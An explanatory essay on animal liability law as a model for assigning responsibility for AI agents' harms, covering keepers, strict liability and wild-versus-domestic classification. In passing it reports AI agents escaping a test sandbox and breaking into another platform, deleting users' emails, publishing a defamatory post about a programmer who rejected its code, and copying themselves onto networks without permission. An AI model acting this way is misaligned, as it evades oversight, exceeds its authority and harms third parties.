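# Liability for escaped animals as a model for responsibility over AI agents

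## Escaped animals, AI agents and the question of who pays

The law of liability for animals determines who pays when an animal injures a person or damages property. Courts in England, and later in other countries that inherited English common law, developed it over several centuries through disputes about straying cattle, biting dogs and menagerie animals. It holds people responsible for acts they neither ordered nor wanted, because the animal itself cannot be held responsible. Since 2009, lawyers and roboticists have proposed applying these rules to machines that act with little supervision. Interest returned in 2026, when AI agents working online began to cause damage that the people running them had not asked for.

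Lawyers call the person legally responsible for an animal its keeper. This is usually the owner or whoever has possession of the animal. By analogy, the keeper of an AI agent is whoever is responsible for what the agent does. Much of the present dispute is about whether that should be the company that built the agent, the business that runs it or the customer who gave it a task.

### Negligence and strict liability

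Animal liability is part of tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible for the injury, even if they had no contract and no crime was committed. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan describes tort as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury, and expects it to govern the most advanced AI as long as regulation that applies before harm occurs stays weak.

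Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. Pearson (2026) explains in *Whodunit?* that the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) gives the example of a man who loses his grip on the horse he is leading through a village. The horse runs wild through the farmers' market. Under a negligence rule, the stallholders recover their losses only if the man failed to take reasonable care, for example by using a worn-out halter or taking a nervous horse into a crowd. Otherwise, they bear the losses themselves.

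Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. The standard example is a dangerous pet. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) imagines that Farmer Jones's pet wolf gets out and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones has to pay for the chickens even if the wolf had been perfectly tame until that day and he had built a good fence. Smith still has to prove that the wolf did it, and keepers have some defenses, so strict liability does not guarantee that the victim will win. It does make the keeper bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, which the victim would bear under negligence.

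The liability rule depends first on the kind of animal, and the common law distinguishes three groups. Wild animals are kinds that people do not generally domesticate and that are likely to do serious harm unless restrained (English statute uses the term "dangerous species"). Their keepers are strictly liable. Domestic animals are kinds that people commonly keep, such as dogs and horses. Their keepers are usually strictly liable only if a further condition is met, above all that they knew the particular animal was dangerous. Keepers of livestock, such as cattle and sheep, must pay for the damage their animals do when they stray onto a neighbour's land, even if the fence was good.

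An animal's classification can decide a case by itself. Scherer points out that if Jones had kept a Chihuahua instead of a wolf, Smith might have received no compensation unless he could show that the dog had been violent before.

### What an AI agent is, and two ways for it to escape

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world with little human direction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses a train journey from Paris to London to show how an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tells a traveller which train to take, and the agent also buys the ticket. The purchase matters to a tort lawyer because, as Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), a system that can affect the world can harm it.

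Agents of this kind are already in ordinary use. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrite whole programs and perform file operations. It also describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, which starts on a schedule, keeps memory between sessions and sends messages in its user's name over WhatsApp, Slack and other services.

The developer builds the model, the operator deploys it as an agent, and the user gives it tasks. One company can be all three, as when an AI laboratory tests its own agent on its own machines. The operator also sets the agent's intended bounds, which limit what it may access, which tools it may use and what tasks it may take on. Just as an animal escapes when it gets out of its keeper's control, an AI agent escapes when it acts outside these bounds, which can happen in two different ways.

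The agent may leave a contained environment. Developers test models in a sandbox, which *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) describes as an isolated computer environment whose only internet access is a narrow channel for bringing in software the tests need. An agent that finds a flaw in that channel and reaches the open internet has escaped much as a wolf escapes from a pen. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

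An agent may also exceed its authority while staying where its operator put it. The closest animal equivalent is a dog that bites a guest in its owner's home. Weinstock mentions agents that deleted people's emails en masse. No barrier failed in such a case, because the agent already had access to the mailbox and used it in a way its user did not want. Krook considers a more serious case, in which a user gives an agent a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it.

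A claimant will have to prove different things depending on whether an AI agent broke out of its confinement or exceeded its authority. The dispute after a break-out is about how well somebody built and monitored the barrier, while in the other case it is about how much access somebody gave the agent and with what instructions. This distinction matters much less under the animal rules, although people often call them rules about escape. England's Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it causes, and the claimant does not have to prove that it escaped.

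### Why both kinds of escape leave a gap

Someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue the agent itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the law currently treats AI as property, with no rights or duties, so it cannot be liable for anything. Weinstock argues that courts redress harms done by people and corporations, which respond to court orders, whereas an agent may not respond to anyone's orders.

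Someone harmed by an AI agent has to find a person to hold liable, and each candidate can say that the act was not theirs. *Acting with AI* observes that the chain of causes is short and easy to see when somebody asks a chatbot to draft an email, because the person types a request, the model produces text and the person decides what to do with it. An agent makes that last decision itself. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) describes AI systems as acting in ways that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not directly control or foresee the particular decision. They would then keep the benefits of the agent while strangers bear the risk.

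Liability is hard to assign when nobody chose the harmful act, but easier when the harm is deliberate. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour has attacked the neighbour, using the dog as a weapon. The same goes for a user who tells an agent to break into a company's servers.

The victim also cannot simply treat the AI agent as the keeper's employee. In law, "agent" has long meant a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is often liable for what the agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify as agents in this sense.

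Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot foresee what the machines will do, so society must either ban them or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm. Animal law is a fair reason to doubt that those are the only choices. No trainer can control a horse at every moment, yet legal systems allowed horses and made a particular person liable for the harm they caused, sometimes only if that person had been careless and sometimes regardless. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that the comparison can be a useful reply to anyone who thinks a machine's autonomy frees the people behind it from responsibility.

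The size of the gap is disputed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, considered the question in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can largely deal with such harm, and that England does not need a special regime. According to UK Human Rights Blog, most of the incidents reported so far would probably support a claim in negligence, but a developer may not have been negligent the first time if the flaw in its sandbox was not reasonably evident. In that case, whether the victim gets anything depends on whether the law requires negligence or imposes strict liability.

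### How the comparison arose

Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu first set out the comparison in full in 2009, in a robotics conference paper called *Robots as Animals*. The paper concerns semi-autonomous robots that would share rooms and streets with people. In the passage that Philosophical Disquisitions quotes, they propose making the owner of such a robot liable for negligent supervision, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. An owner who had supervised the robot properly would owe nothing on this basis.

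A year later, the same authors, now with Micaela Gomez, proposed a different distinction. *Liability in Robotics* (Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues, 2010) held that the distinction that matters is between dangerous robots and safe ones. It drew on the treatment of dangerous dogs and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous class. The change is significant because courts judge negligent supervision after somebody has been hurt, while legislatures use bans to decide beforehand which machines people may keep at all.

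The lawyer Matthew Scherer introduced the comparison with wild animals in a 2016 essay. He didn't expect Congress to pass an AI liability statute, and predicted that American courts would reason from the nearest familiar thing, as common-law courts usually do with something new. He offered five candidates: corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners. He suggested that the law might treat particularly risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. On this view, an AI system could move into the domestic class by establishing a safety record, which an individual wolf cannot do.

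Scherer returned to the subject in a 2018 law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Pearson's summary, the article considers liability for animals, for children and for agents in the traditional legal sense and, despite its title, favours a combination of rules from the law on agents. Scherer also argued against making AI systems legal persons, because the companies now responsible for them would feel less need to rein them in. By then, other writers had criticised the comparison with animals, some of them objecting that robots, unlike animals, are manufactured.

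The earlier discussion was about machines that few people had encountered. By 2026 agents were acting online in large numbers, with passwords and sometimes money, and writers returned to the comparison with animals. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues sort agents into kinds of canine, from the Pomeranian to the wolf. Krook suggests that a user who releases an agent "into the wild" may be doing something like letting loose a wild animal, and proposes reworking the Animals Act into a new statute on AI agents. The Act would need some adapting, since it deals with compensation and Krook's paper is mainly about crime. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the law professor Anat Lior uses the example of an escaped tiger to explain why those who use AI should pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they were at fault. Lior concedes that this view is not popular at the moment.

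UK Human Rights Blog considers the same idea through a related rule. In 1866, in a case about water that burst from a mill owner's reservoir into a mine, Lord Blackburn held that anyone who keeps on his land a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his peril. His examples included straying cattle. Later courts have confined the rule to isolated escapes from land. The blog finds that Blackburn's words fit an AI agent well enough, but doubts that English judges will use them to create a broader strict liability, because most of the reported incidents can already support a negligence claim.

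Opposition has grown along with the interest. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a growing number of tort scholars who want to hold AI to the strict liability standard that applies to lion tamers and users of dynamite, but it argues against applying that standard to every AI harm. Pearson rejects the liability rules for wild animals, principals and parents as models for AI, and would not hold ordinary users liable for merely careless use.

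### The order of decisions

The animal cases provide a workable order for the questions involved in allocating responsibility for an AI agent's act. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* treats the standard of liability as a separate question, which arises only after responsibility has been assigned to one or more legal persons. Krook, following the Animals Act, likewise starts with the keeper, then asks whether the animal belongs to a dangerous species, and only then whether strict liability applies.

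The claimant must first identify a keeper, because without one there is nobody to sue. The next question is whether the agent resembles a wild or a domestic animal. If it resembles a wild one, strict liability does not depend on what the keeper knew about it, but if it resembles a domestic one, the claimant normally has to prove that the keeper knew this particular agent was dangerous, a requirement called scienter. The harm must also come from the characteristic danger, the risk that led the law to impose strict liability, such as a bear's tendency to maul. The keeper may then raise excuses, for instance that the victim brought the injury on himself.

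A claimant who fails at one of these steps can still argue negligence. The case then depends on what a reasonable keeper would have done to prevent the escape and to respond once it happened. The choice of rule is still open for AI agents, though it was settled long ago for real tigers, and Lior considers this uncertainty the biggest gap in the law. A court or legislature has to choose between strict liability and negligence. It must also decide whether the animal rules work better than the two main alternatives, product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, and vicarious liability, which makes employers and principals pay for the wrongs of those who act for them.

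## Finding the keeper: owners, users, developers and agents nobody claims

### Who counts as a keeper

In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, places strict liability on an animal's owner or possessor. In England, section 6 of the Animals Act 1971 defines a keeper as anyone who owns or possesses the animal. The head of a household is also a keeper if a member of the household under sixteen owns or possesses the animal, so a victim can sue an adult who probably has money to pay damages instead of the child.

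One animal can have several keepers, because the Act makes "any person who is a keeper" of a dangerous animal liable. Suppose a circus lends its tiger to a film company. The circus is a keeper because it owns the tiger, and the film company is a keeper because it has possession. If the tiger mauls someone, that person can sue either or both.

The rule for straying livestock is narrower, because only possession counts. A farmer looking after another person's cattle must pay if they trample a neighbour's crops. Under the Act, someone who takes in an animal to stop it causing damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become a keeper merely by holding it for that purpose. This protection does not cover a kennel that boards dogs for a fee.

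Under article 1243 of the French *Code civil*, the owner of an animal, or the person using it for as long as the use lasts, is liable for the damage it causes. The sponsors of a bill in the Assemblée nationale feared for bull-running festivals because the breeders who supply the bulls, or the organisers, can be liable for an accident without having done anything wrong. French courts have long refused to excuse an owner simply for being careful. In a case translated on the website of the University of Texas School of Law, a mule knocked flints off a wall and the falling stones caused harm. An appeal court excused the mule's owner because he had not been careless, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision.

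### When keeping ends

After an animal escapes, the person who kept it may no longer count as its keeper. Under the older common law, people owned a wild animal only while they held it captive, so one that escaped and returned to its natural state belonged to nobody. A man whose wolf had gone back to the forest could therefore argue that it was no longer his when it bit someone.

Section 6 removes that argument in England. If a person stops owning or possessing an animal, whoever was its keeper immediately beforehand remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. This rule matters most for wild and abandoned animals. If a dog slips its lead, its owner still owns it and remains a keeper for that reason alone. An owner who leaves the dog in the countryside may have given up ownership, but he stays liable until someone else becomes its keeper.

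The French article reaches a similar result for escapes. In the translation given in The Connexion's *Are you responsible if your dog bites a burglar in France?*, it applies "whether the animal was under their supervision or had strayed or escaped". It does not mention abandonment, but Article 1249 of the Chinese Civil Code, in the English text published by China Justice Observer, makes the original keeper or custodian liable for damage an animal causes while it is abandoned or at large.

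In all three countries, losing control of an animal does not end responsibility for it. Under an equivalent rule for AI agents, operators would remain liable even if they lost the password or announced that they had given up the agent.

A victim still has to find the person whom the rule makes liable, which can be hard. According to Caixin's *Why Chinese Courts Are Penalizing the People Who Feed Stray Pets* (2026), the original owners of stray animals in China are untraceable, so victims bring claims against the people who feed them.

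The best-known case began in April 2023, when a badminton player named Wu fractured his ankle at a hall in Shanghai and said he had landed on a stray cat. The court first ordered Xiao, a man who regularly fed the cat, to pay more than 240,000 yuan (about $33,000), as Quan (2024) reported in *Shanghai court to rehear case of cat-related badminton injury*. It then ordered a retrial amid heated debate online. The second judgment cut Xiao's share to 20 percent, or 48,039 yuan. The company running the hall had to pay the remaining 192,158 yuan, according to Shine's *Compensation reprieve for cat lover in badminton injury case*.

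Caixin reports that the retrial court required a keeper both to care for the animal and to have exclusive control over it. Feeding a cat, naming it and taking it to the vet did not amount to keeping it. Xiao still had to pay something because the court found that his feeding had contributed to the risk.

Other Chinese courts have been more willing to hold feeders responsible. After a stray dog knocked a man down and broke several of his ribs, a court in Guizhou province held that a resident who often fed the dog had become its "de facto caretaker", according to Sixth Tone's *Guizhou Court Holds Man Who Fed Stray Dog Liable for Dog's Actions*. The Shanghai retrial is the better model for AI agents, because many people contribute to an agent's operation without being able to stop it.

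### Developer, operator, user and host

The Animals Act applies only to animals, and its test of ownership or possession fits software poorly. The developer usually owns the model, while the operator owns the accounts and instructions that turn it into an agent. The company that rents out the servers possesses the physical machine. Read literally, section 6 might make all three keepers, even if the server company doesn't know the agent exists.

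Ownership and possession of an animal matter because they usually identify a person who can restrain it, who profits from it and whom a victim can find. With an AI agent, these may be different people.

| Candidate | Can they restrain the agent? | Do they profit? | Can a victim find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's servers; hardly at all once others have downloaded it | Usually, through fees for using the model | Usually, since most are known companies |
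| Operator | Yes: the operator sets the agent's access and can stop it | Yes, through the agent's work or sales | Easily if it is a business; perhaps never if it is an anonymous individual |
| User | Only through the task, unless the user is also the operator | Yes, through the result of the task | Often through account records, unless the user hides behind a false identity |
| Computing host | Yes, by switching off the machine, but it may not know what is running | Yes, through rent that does not depend on what the agent does | Usually, since most are businesses |

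Control should count most, because making people pay for an agent they cannot restrain compensates the victim but does little to prevent the next accident. By this test, the operator is the natural keeper. In the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock gives the example of an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline did not want to honour. The airline met all three criteria, since it had put the chatbot to work and could withdraw it, stood to gain from it, and was easy to sue.

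The host is a weaker candidate, because switching off a machine is a crude form of control and the host may have no reason to use it. But a host that ignored a warning about an agent on its servers could be negligent without being the agent's keeper, just as the badminton company in Shanghai paid most of the damages although the cat was not its pet. The Animals Act also suggests that a host should not become a runaway agent's keeper just by isolating it to stop it doing damage.

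### Should it be the user or the developer?

Krook's proposed reworking of the Animals Act would treat the user of an AI agent as its keeper. A user who released an agent of a dangerous kind and lost control of it would be liable for the harm, regardless of intent. Krook's examples of dangerous agents include those with known criminal features and those built on inadequately tested open models. The user must also have known of the danger, which the Act does not require for dangerous species.

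There is a good argument for treating the user as the keeper, because the user starts the agent, gives it its objective and receives the benefit. Liability would also give people a reason to think before handing an agent their credit card. The argument is strongest for someone who rents a server, installs an agent and connects it to a bank account, because that person is both user and operator. It is much weaker for someone who asks a travel company's agent to book a hotel, because the traveller cannot see the agent's standing instructions or change its permissions, and so can do little to prevent an accident.

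The first argument for treating the developer as the keeper is that developers know more about the agent than users do. They train the model, build its safeguards and test how it fails, while users often have no way to foresee what an agent will do. Krook accepts much of this and argues that developers, as experts, probably owe a higher standard of care than ordinary users. Krook also considers strict criminal liability for developers whose agents endanger whole societies, by analogy with chemical manufacturers whose products get into the water or air.

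Animal law adds an argument based on who has possession. A breeder who sells a puppy stops being its keeper once the buyer takes it home, but a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers never hands the model over. Each step the agent takes with the model passes through the developer's machines, and the developer can cut the customer off. The developer is therefore more like a stable that hires out horses than like a breeder.

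Developers can reasonably object that treating them all as keepers would make them liable for their customers' carelessness. They serve very large numbers of customers and cannot know what each one has connected to the model. A user may have deliberately defeated the safeguards, and an agent may use models from several companies, none of which sees the whole task.

The animal rules help here because they allow more than one keeper. The operator could be a keeper in every case. The developer could be a second keeper while it runs the model on its own servers, with a right to recover what it paid from a careless operator. Users would be keepers only if they also controlled the agent's permissions. The victim could collect from one of the companies without waiting for them to agree on how to divide the cost.

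### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can then no longer switch it off. Krook points out that users of such models may not need an account, so there may be no record of who is running a particular agent.

Here the developer resembles the breeder who has sold the puppy. Whoever downloads the model and runs it as an agent becomes that agent's keeper. Section 6 then gives the victim limited help, because it keeps a former keeper liable only until another person becomes a keeper, even if nobody can identify that person. The developer can point out that somebody must have started the agent, which leaves the victim with an unknown defendant.

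A legislature could close this gap by keeping the developer liable until it named the person who took over. Few developers of open models could name that person, so most would be liable for every untraceable use of their models. Some would stop publishing their models, which could be a loss or a benefit, depending largely on how dangerous the models are.

The Chinese Civil Code has a rule of this stricter kind for ultra-hazardous things, such as highly toxic or radioactive materials. Under article 1241, according to China Justice Observer, the owner of such a thing is liable for damage it causes after being lost or abandoned. Under article 1242, anyone who illegally possesses such a thing is liable, and the owner shares the liability unless he proves that he took a high degree of care to prevent the taking. The second rule would be a sensible starting point for stolen models, because a developer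 whose weights are stolen loses control of them unwillingly but has chosen how well to guard them.

If a developer deliberately published the model, ordinary negligence may be the more realistic claim. The victim would argue that a reasonable developer would have tested the model further or kept it private, without having to show that the developer was its keeper.

### An agent with an anonymous operator

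In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer, and at first nobody knew who was running the agent. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) describes how the agent, using an account called crabby-rathbun, submitted code meant to make Matplotlib slightly faster. When Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent replied with a link to its post, which accused him of prejudice.

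The operator came forward mid-month but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's explanation on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find and fix bugs and blog about its work. When it reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. By the operator's account, nobody ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

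The operator's precautions mainly protected the operator. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. After the attack appeared, the operator left the agent running for six more days.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are informed guesses, since nobody can check the operator's statement. They matter more for deciding how blameworthy the keeper was than for identifying the keeper. If there was an agent at all, its keeper was the person who configured it and could have stopped it, whether or not that person ordered the post.

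Weinstock classes this agent as a "fox", meaning a fairly harmless agent with no owner. That description no longer fits, because the agent had a keeper throughout, though Shambaugh did not know whom to name in a claim. Weinstock also uses "wild" differently from tort law, applying it to agents that answer to nobody, whereas a captive wild animal in tort law has a keeper.

The model companies would not have been good substitutes for the missing operator either. Each supplied only part of the agent's computation, and the operator had set it up so that none of them could supervise the whole. But they may have held records that could help identify the operator. Shambaugh asked GitHub, the site where the agent had submitted its code, to preserve the agent's account as a public record.

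### Agents left running and agents that create agents

An agent can keep running after its task is over because the person who set it up has forgotten it. Weinstock compares such agents to stray dogs, and Krook quotes Jonathan Zittrain, one of Weinstock's Harvard colleagues, who likens them to satellites put into orbit and forgotten. Under the rule in Section 6, the last keeper, even one who has forgotten the agent, remains its keeper until someone else takes over. The rule is of little use if the last keeper was a company that has since dissolved, or a person who has died without money.

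The keeper is harder to find when an agent divides its task among other agents, which may create more agents in turn. Weinstock accepts that people are responsible for an agent that their own agent makes, but expects some chains of agents to have so many layers that nobody can connect the harm to a person. Krook adds that each generation is further removed from the user's original instructions, which makes it harder to show that the user could have foreseen the result.

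Under animal law, the owner of a cow normally owns her calf and is therefore also its keeper. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the keeper of the first agent would also be the keeper of all its descendants. Having to prove foreseeability is an obstacle to a negligence claim, but foreseeability does not affect who owns the calf. The rule answers the question of principle, so the remaining difficulty is one of evidence.

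*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imagined example to show how poor the evidence of who runs an agent could be. In 2030, a householder accepts an app's offer to improve a slow internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model, while a group of small, cheap agents examines nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. Records show that one agent approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

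Under the rule about calves, the keeper of the app's agent would be liable for the copies, but not for an outside agent that somebody else had placed where the copies would encounter it, just as a farmer is not liable for a stranger's bull that joins his herd. Without records showing which agent came from which, a court could not tell the copies from the outside agent.

### Identifiers and algorithmic corporations

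The simplest remedy is to label every agent with its owner's name. Weinstock suggests that agents carry an identifier for their owner, like a dog's collar, and that a bank's website refuse entry to any agent without one. Arbel and colleagues call a reliable link between an AI's actions and the human in charge "thin identity", and compare it with the identity checks banks make on their customers.

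Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability and will therefore prefer agents that others cannot trace. Copying an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. A voluntary identification scheme would mostly attract careful operators, who are easy to find anyway. It would catch the rest only if banks, shops and hosts refused agents without identifiers.

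Krook raises a different objection, that a user can start again with a new identifier if a court or website penalises the old one. This is a strong objection to punishing the agent, but it is weaker when the purpose is to find the keeper, because a properly checked new identifier leads back to the same person.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that liability for humans will be enough. They compare the keeper of an AI agent to Wal-Mart after an employee commits murder. The company may have chosen and supervised its staff carefully, and the employee could most easily have prevented the crime. They argue that the law should also impose costs on AI agents themselves, which pursue goals and change course when an action costs more.

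A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. They therefore want to sort AI systems into stable groups that share the same goals, which they call "thick identity".

Their proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would accompany each of its official acts, and the AI manager could give other systems limited permission to use the certificate. Because AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, the manager would have a reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with systems whose goals matched its own. A-corps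 that chose badly would tend to run out of resources.

The A-corp would give a victim a named defendant and a list of owners, which is more than Shambaugh had. However, the certificate helps identify who is behind an act only when someone demands it, as they might before signing a contract or making a loan. Victims are most likely to need to find a keeper when an agent has done something that takes no certificate, such as breaking into a server or publishing an insult on a website that doesn't require one.

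The proposal also differs from animal law in when owners are liable. Arbel and colleagues say that owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, whereas the keeper of a tiger is liable even where he could not have prevented it. An A-corp with little money could therefore leave a victim worse off than the animal rule would, unless the law required it to hold enough capital or insurance.

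### Signs of the wrong keeper

A court may have chosen the wrong keeper if the person who pays cannot change the agent's permissions or shut it down, because the same agent can then do the same harm again. In the Shanghai case, Xiao could have stopped feeding the cat, but the company running the hall was much better able to keep animals away from the players.

Another warning sign is that the defendant was merely the easiest person to find. Caixin describes this problem with people who feed strays, and Krook identifies an equivalent for AI agents. Some agents can hire people online to run physical errands. When the user is anonymous, the authorities may be tempted to hold the person who ran the errand responsible, because that may be the only human they can identify. Someone who delivered a parcel without knowing what the agent was doing is less able to control it than Xiao was to control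 the cat.

Naming the wrong keeper can also discourage people who reduce the danger. Caixin warns that pursuing people who feed strays discourages the residents who have the animals neutered and notice when they are ill, which could leave more animals unmonitored. A host that isolates a runaway agent, or a security researcher who captures a copy to study it, could be discouraged in the same way if holding the agent were enough to make them its keeper. Operators who see that courts pursue whoever is visible also have more reason to stay anonymous.

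## Deciding whether an agent counts as wild or domestic

Once a claimant identifies a keeper, a court has to classify the animal as wild or domestic, which determines whether the claimant must prove knowledge or carelessness. To classify AI agents the same way, a court would need to know what separates the two classes and which part of an agent it is classifying.

### The American and English tests

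Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. In the text reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, the definition of a wild animal has two elements, and a claimant needs both:

- The animal belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated.
- Animals in that category are likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.

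In England, section 2(1) of the Animals Act 1971 makes any keeper of an animal liable for the damage it does if it belongs to a dangerous species. Section 6(2) defines a dangerous species, again with two elements:

- People do not commonly domesticate the species in the British Islands.
- Its fully grown animals normally have characteristics that make them likely, unless restrained, to cause severe damage, or that make any damage they do cause likely to be severe.

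The American definition depends on personal injury. Agents that work online mostly damage data, finances and reputations, so an American judge who read section 22 literally would rarely call one wild. The English definition refers to severe damage, which can include damage to property. It also covers animals that rarely cause harm but cause a great deal when they do. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) suggests that even foxes, kangaroos and grey squirrels may qualify.

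Under both definitions, a judge must consider the animal as if it were unrestrained. English judges must also consider fully grown animals, so even a lion cub belongs to a dangerous species. For AI, these conditions suggest judging a model with its safeguards off and with good tools, even if the operator gave it poor ones.

### A tame elephant and a bad-tempered camel

Courts classify animals by kind, not individually. The best-known example is the Queen's Bench Division's *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957). The circus's trainer and grooms walked its six Burmese elephants several times a day past a funfair booth where a married couple, the Behrenses, were on show. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, the couple's manager had brought in a small dog, against the circus's rules. The dog ran out and snapped at an elephant, which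 chased it. Other elephants followed, and the booth fell on Mrs Behrens, seriously injuring her. None of the elephants had directly attacked anyone.

The circus denied that its elephants were wild or dangerous, and the official law report describes the animal as a "tame Burmese circus elephant". The circus was still strictly liable, because the law classed elephants as dangerous however tame the individual elephant was. Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd* summarises the rule as being that the owner of a wild animal is liable even if the animal is tame.

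The same approach can also defeat a victim's claim. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a visitor to a zoo was feeding apples to a camel when it seized and crushed his hand. He argued that camels were wild animals, at least in England. The Court of Appeal held that they were domestic, because people everywhere used them to carry loads and none lived in the wild. The visitor therefore had to prove that the zoo's owner either knew this camel tended to bite or had been negligent. He could prove neither, so he received no damages.

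Judges decide an animal's class as a question of law, with help from expert witnesses, and later courts follow the precedent. This makes the law predictable, but it can preserve mistakes. For example, a small population of wild two-humped camels survives in the Gobi Desert, although the judges in 1940 believed there were none. An outdated precedent would be a more serious problem for AI models, because they change much faster than animals do.

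An animal's class can also change with the wording of the test. The Act refers to domestication in the British Islands, where few people keep camels. In 1980, an English judge held that the camel was a dangerous species under the Act, in a claim by Dorothy Tutin, who had fallen from one during a race. In Burma, where elephants were working animals, the court in *Maung Kyaw Dun v. Ma Kyin* would not hold an elephant's owner liable without proof of negligence. An animal's class therefore depends partly on what it can do and partly on how people in a particular place live with it.

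### How narrow is a kind?

A court that classifies animals by kind still has to decide how narrowly to define the kind. The Washington Court of Appeals faced this issue in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015). Jay Rhodes, aged 82, let his friend Rodney MacHugh keep livestock on his land. In August 2012, MacHugh's new ram knocked Rhodes down and butted him for up to half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes had concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken sternum and shoulder, and he spent 16 days in hospital.

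The ram had always been friendly, and Rhodes refused to accuse MacHugh of negligence, so his claim could succeed only if the law treated rams as a dangerous kind of animal. A comment in the Restatement gave him some support by suggesting that courts might in future impose strict liability for sexes or breeds that are unusually dangerous for their species, without proof that the owner knew the individual animal was dangerous.

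The court accepted that rams are more dangerous than ewes but refused to judge them separately. Farmers have always kept rams, and the temper that makes them dangerous is linked to their usefulness for breeding. People who raise sheep know the risk. Anyone else can still sue for negligence, and the owner of a ram must take more precautions than the owner of a ewe. The court noted that the legislature could change the rule, as it had already done for dog bites.

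English law allows divisions finer than species, because section 11 of the Animals Act 1971 defines "species" to include sub-species and variety. According to *Animals*, an online chapter of the textbook *Street on Torts*, different breeds of dog seem to count as sub-species.

The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because developers sell successive versions of a model under similar names. A court that followed the Washington approach might put all the versions in one class, including a new one far more capable than the others. Under the English definition, each version could count as a variety and be classified separately.

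### Sorting by use in Germany

German law gives more weight to what the animal is for. Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, anyone who keeps an animal is generally strictly liable for the harm it does. But a keeper whose domestic animal serves his occupation, business or livelihood can avoid liability by proving that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that the harm would have happened even with such care. The German parliament added this exception in 1908, mainly to help farmers and small businesses.

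If a pet dog bites a postman, the family that keeps it has to pay, however careful they were. If a sheepdog bites a postman, the shepherd can avoid liability by proving care, because the dog is a domestic animal kept for work. A circus can't use this exception for its tiger, which is kept for work but isn't a domestic animal.

This division would produce odd results for AI agents. A retired teacher who used an agent to pay household bills would be strictly liable for its mistakes, but a bank that used the same agent to handle millions of payments could avoid liability by proving it had taken care. The bank's agent could do far more damage, and the bank is better able to monitor it and insure against accidents. The 1908 exception protected people who depended on their animals and could not easily afford to pay for accidents, and few large operators are in that position.

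The burden of proof is the more useful part of section 833. An operator has the agent's logs and knows how it supervised the agent, so requiring the operator to prove it took care is fairer than requiring an injured stranger to prove the operator was careless.

### Weinstock's canine framework

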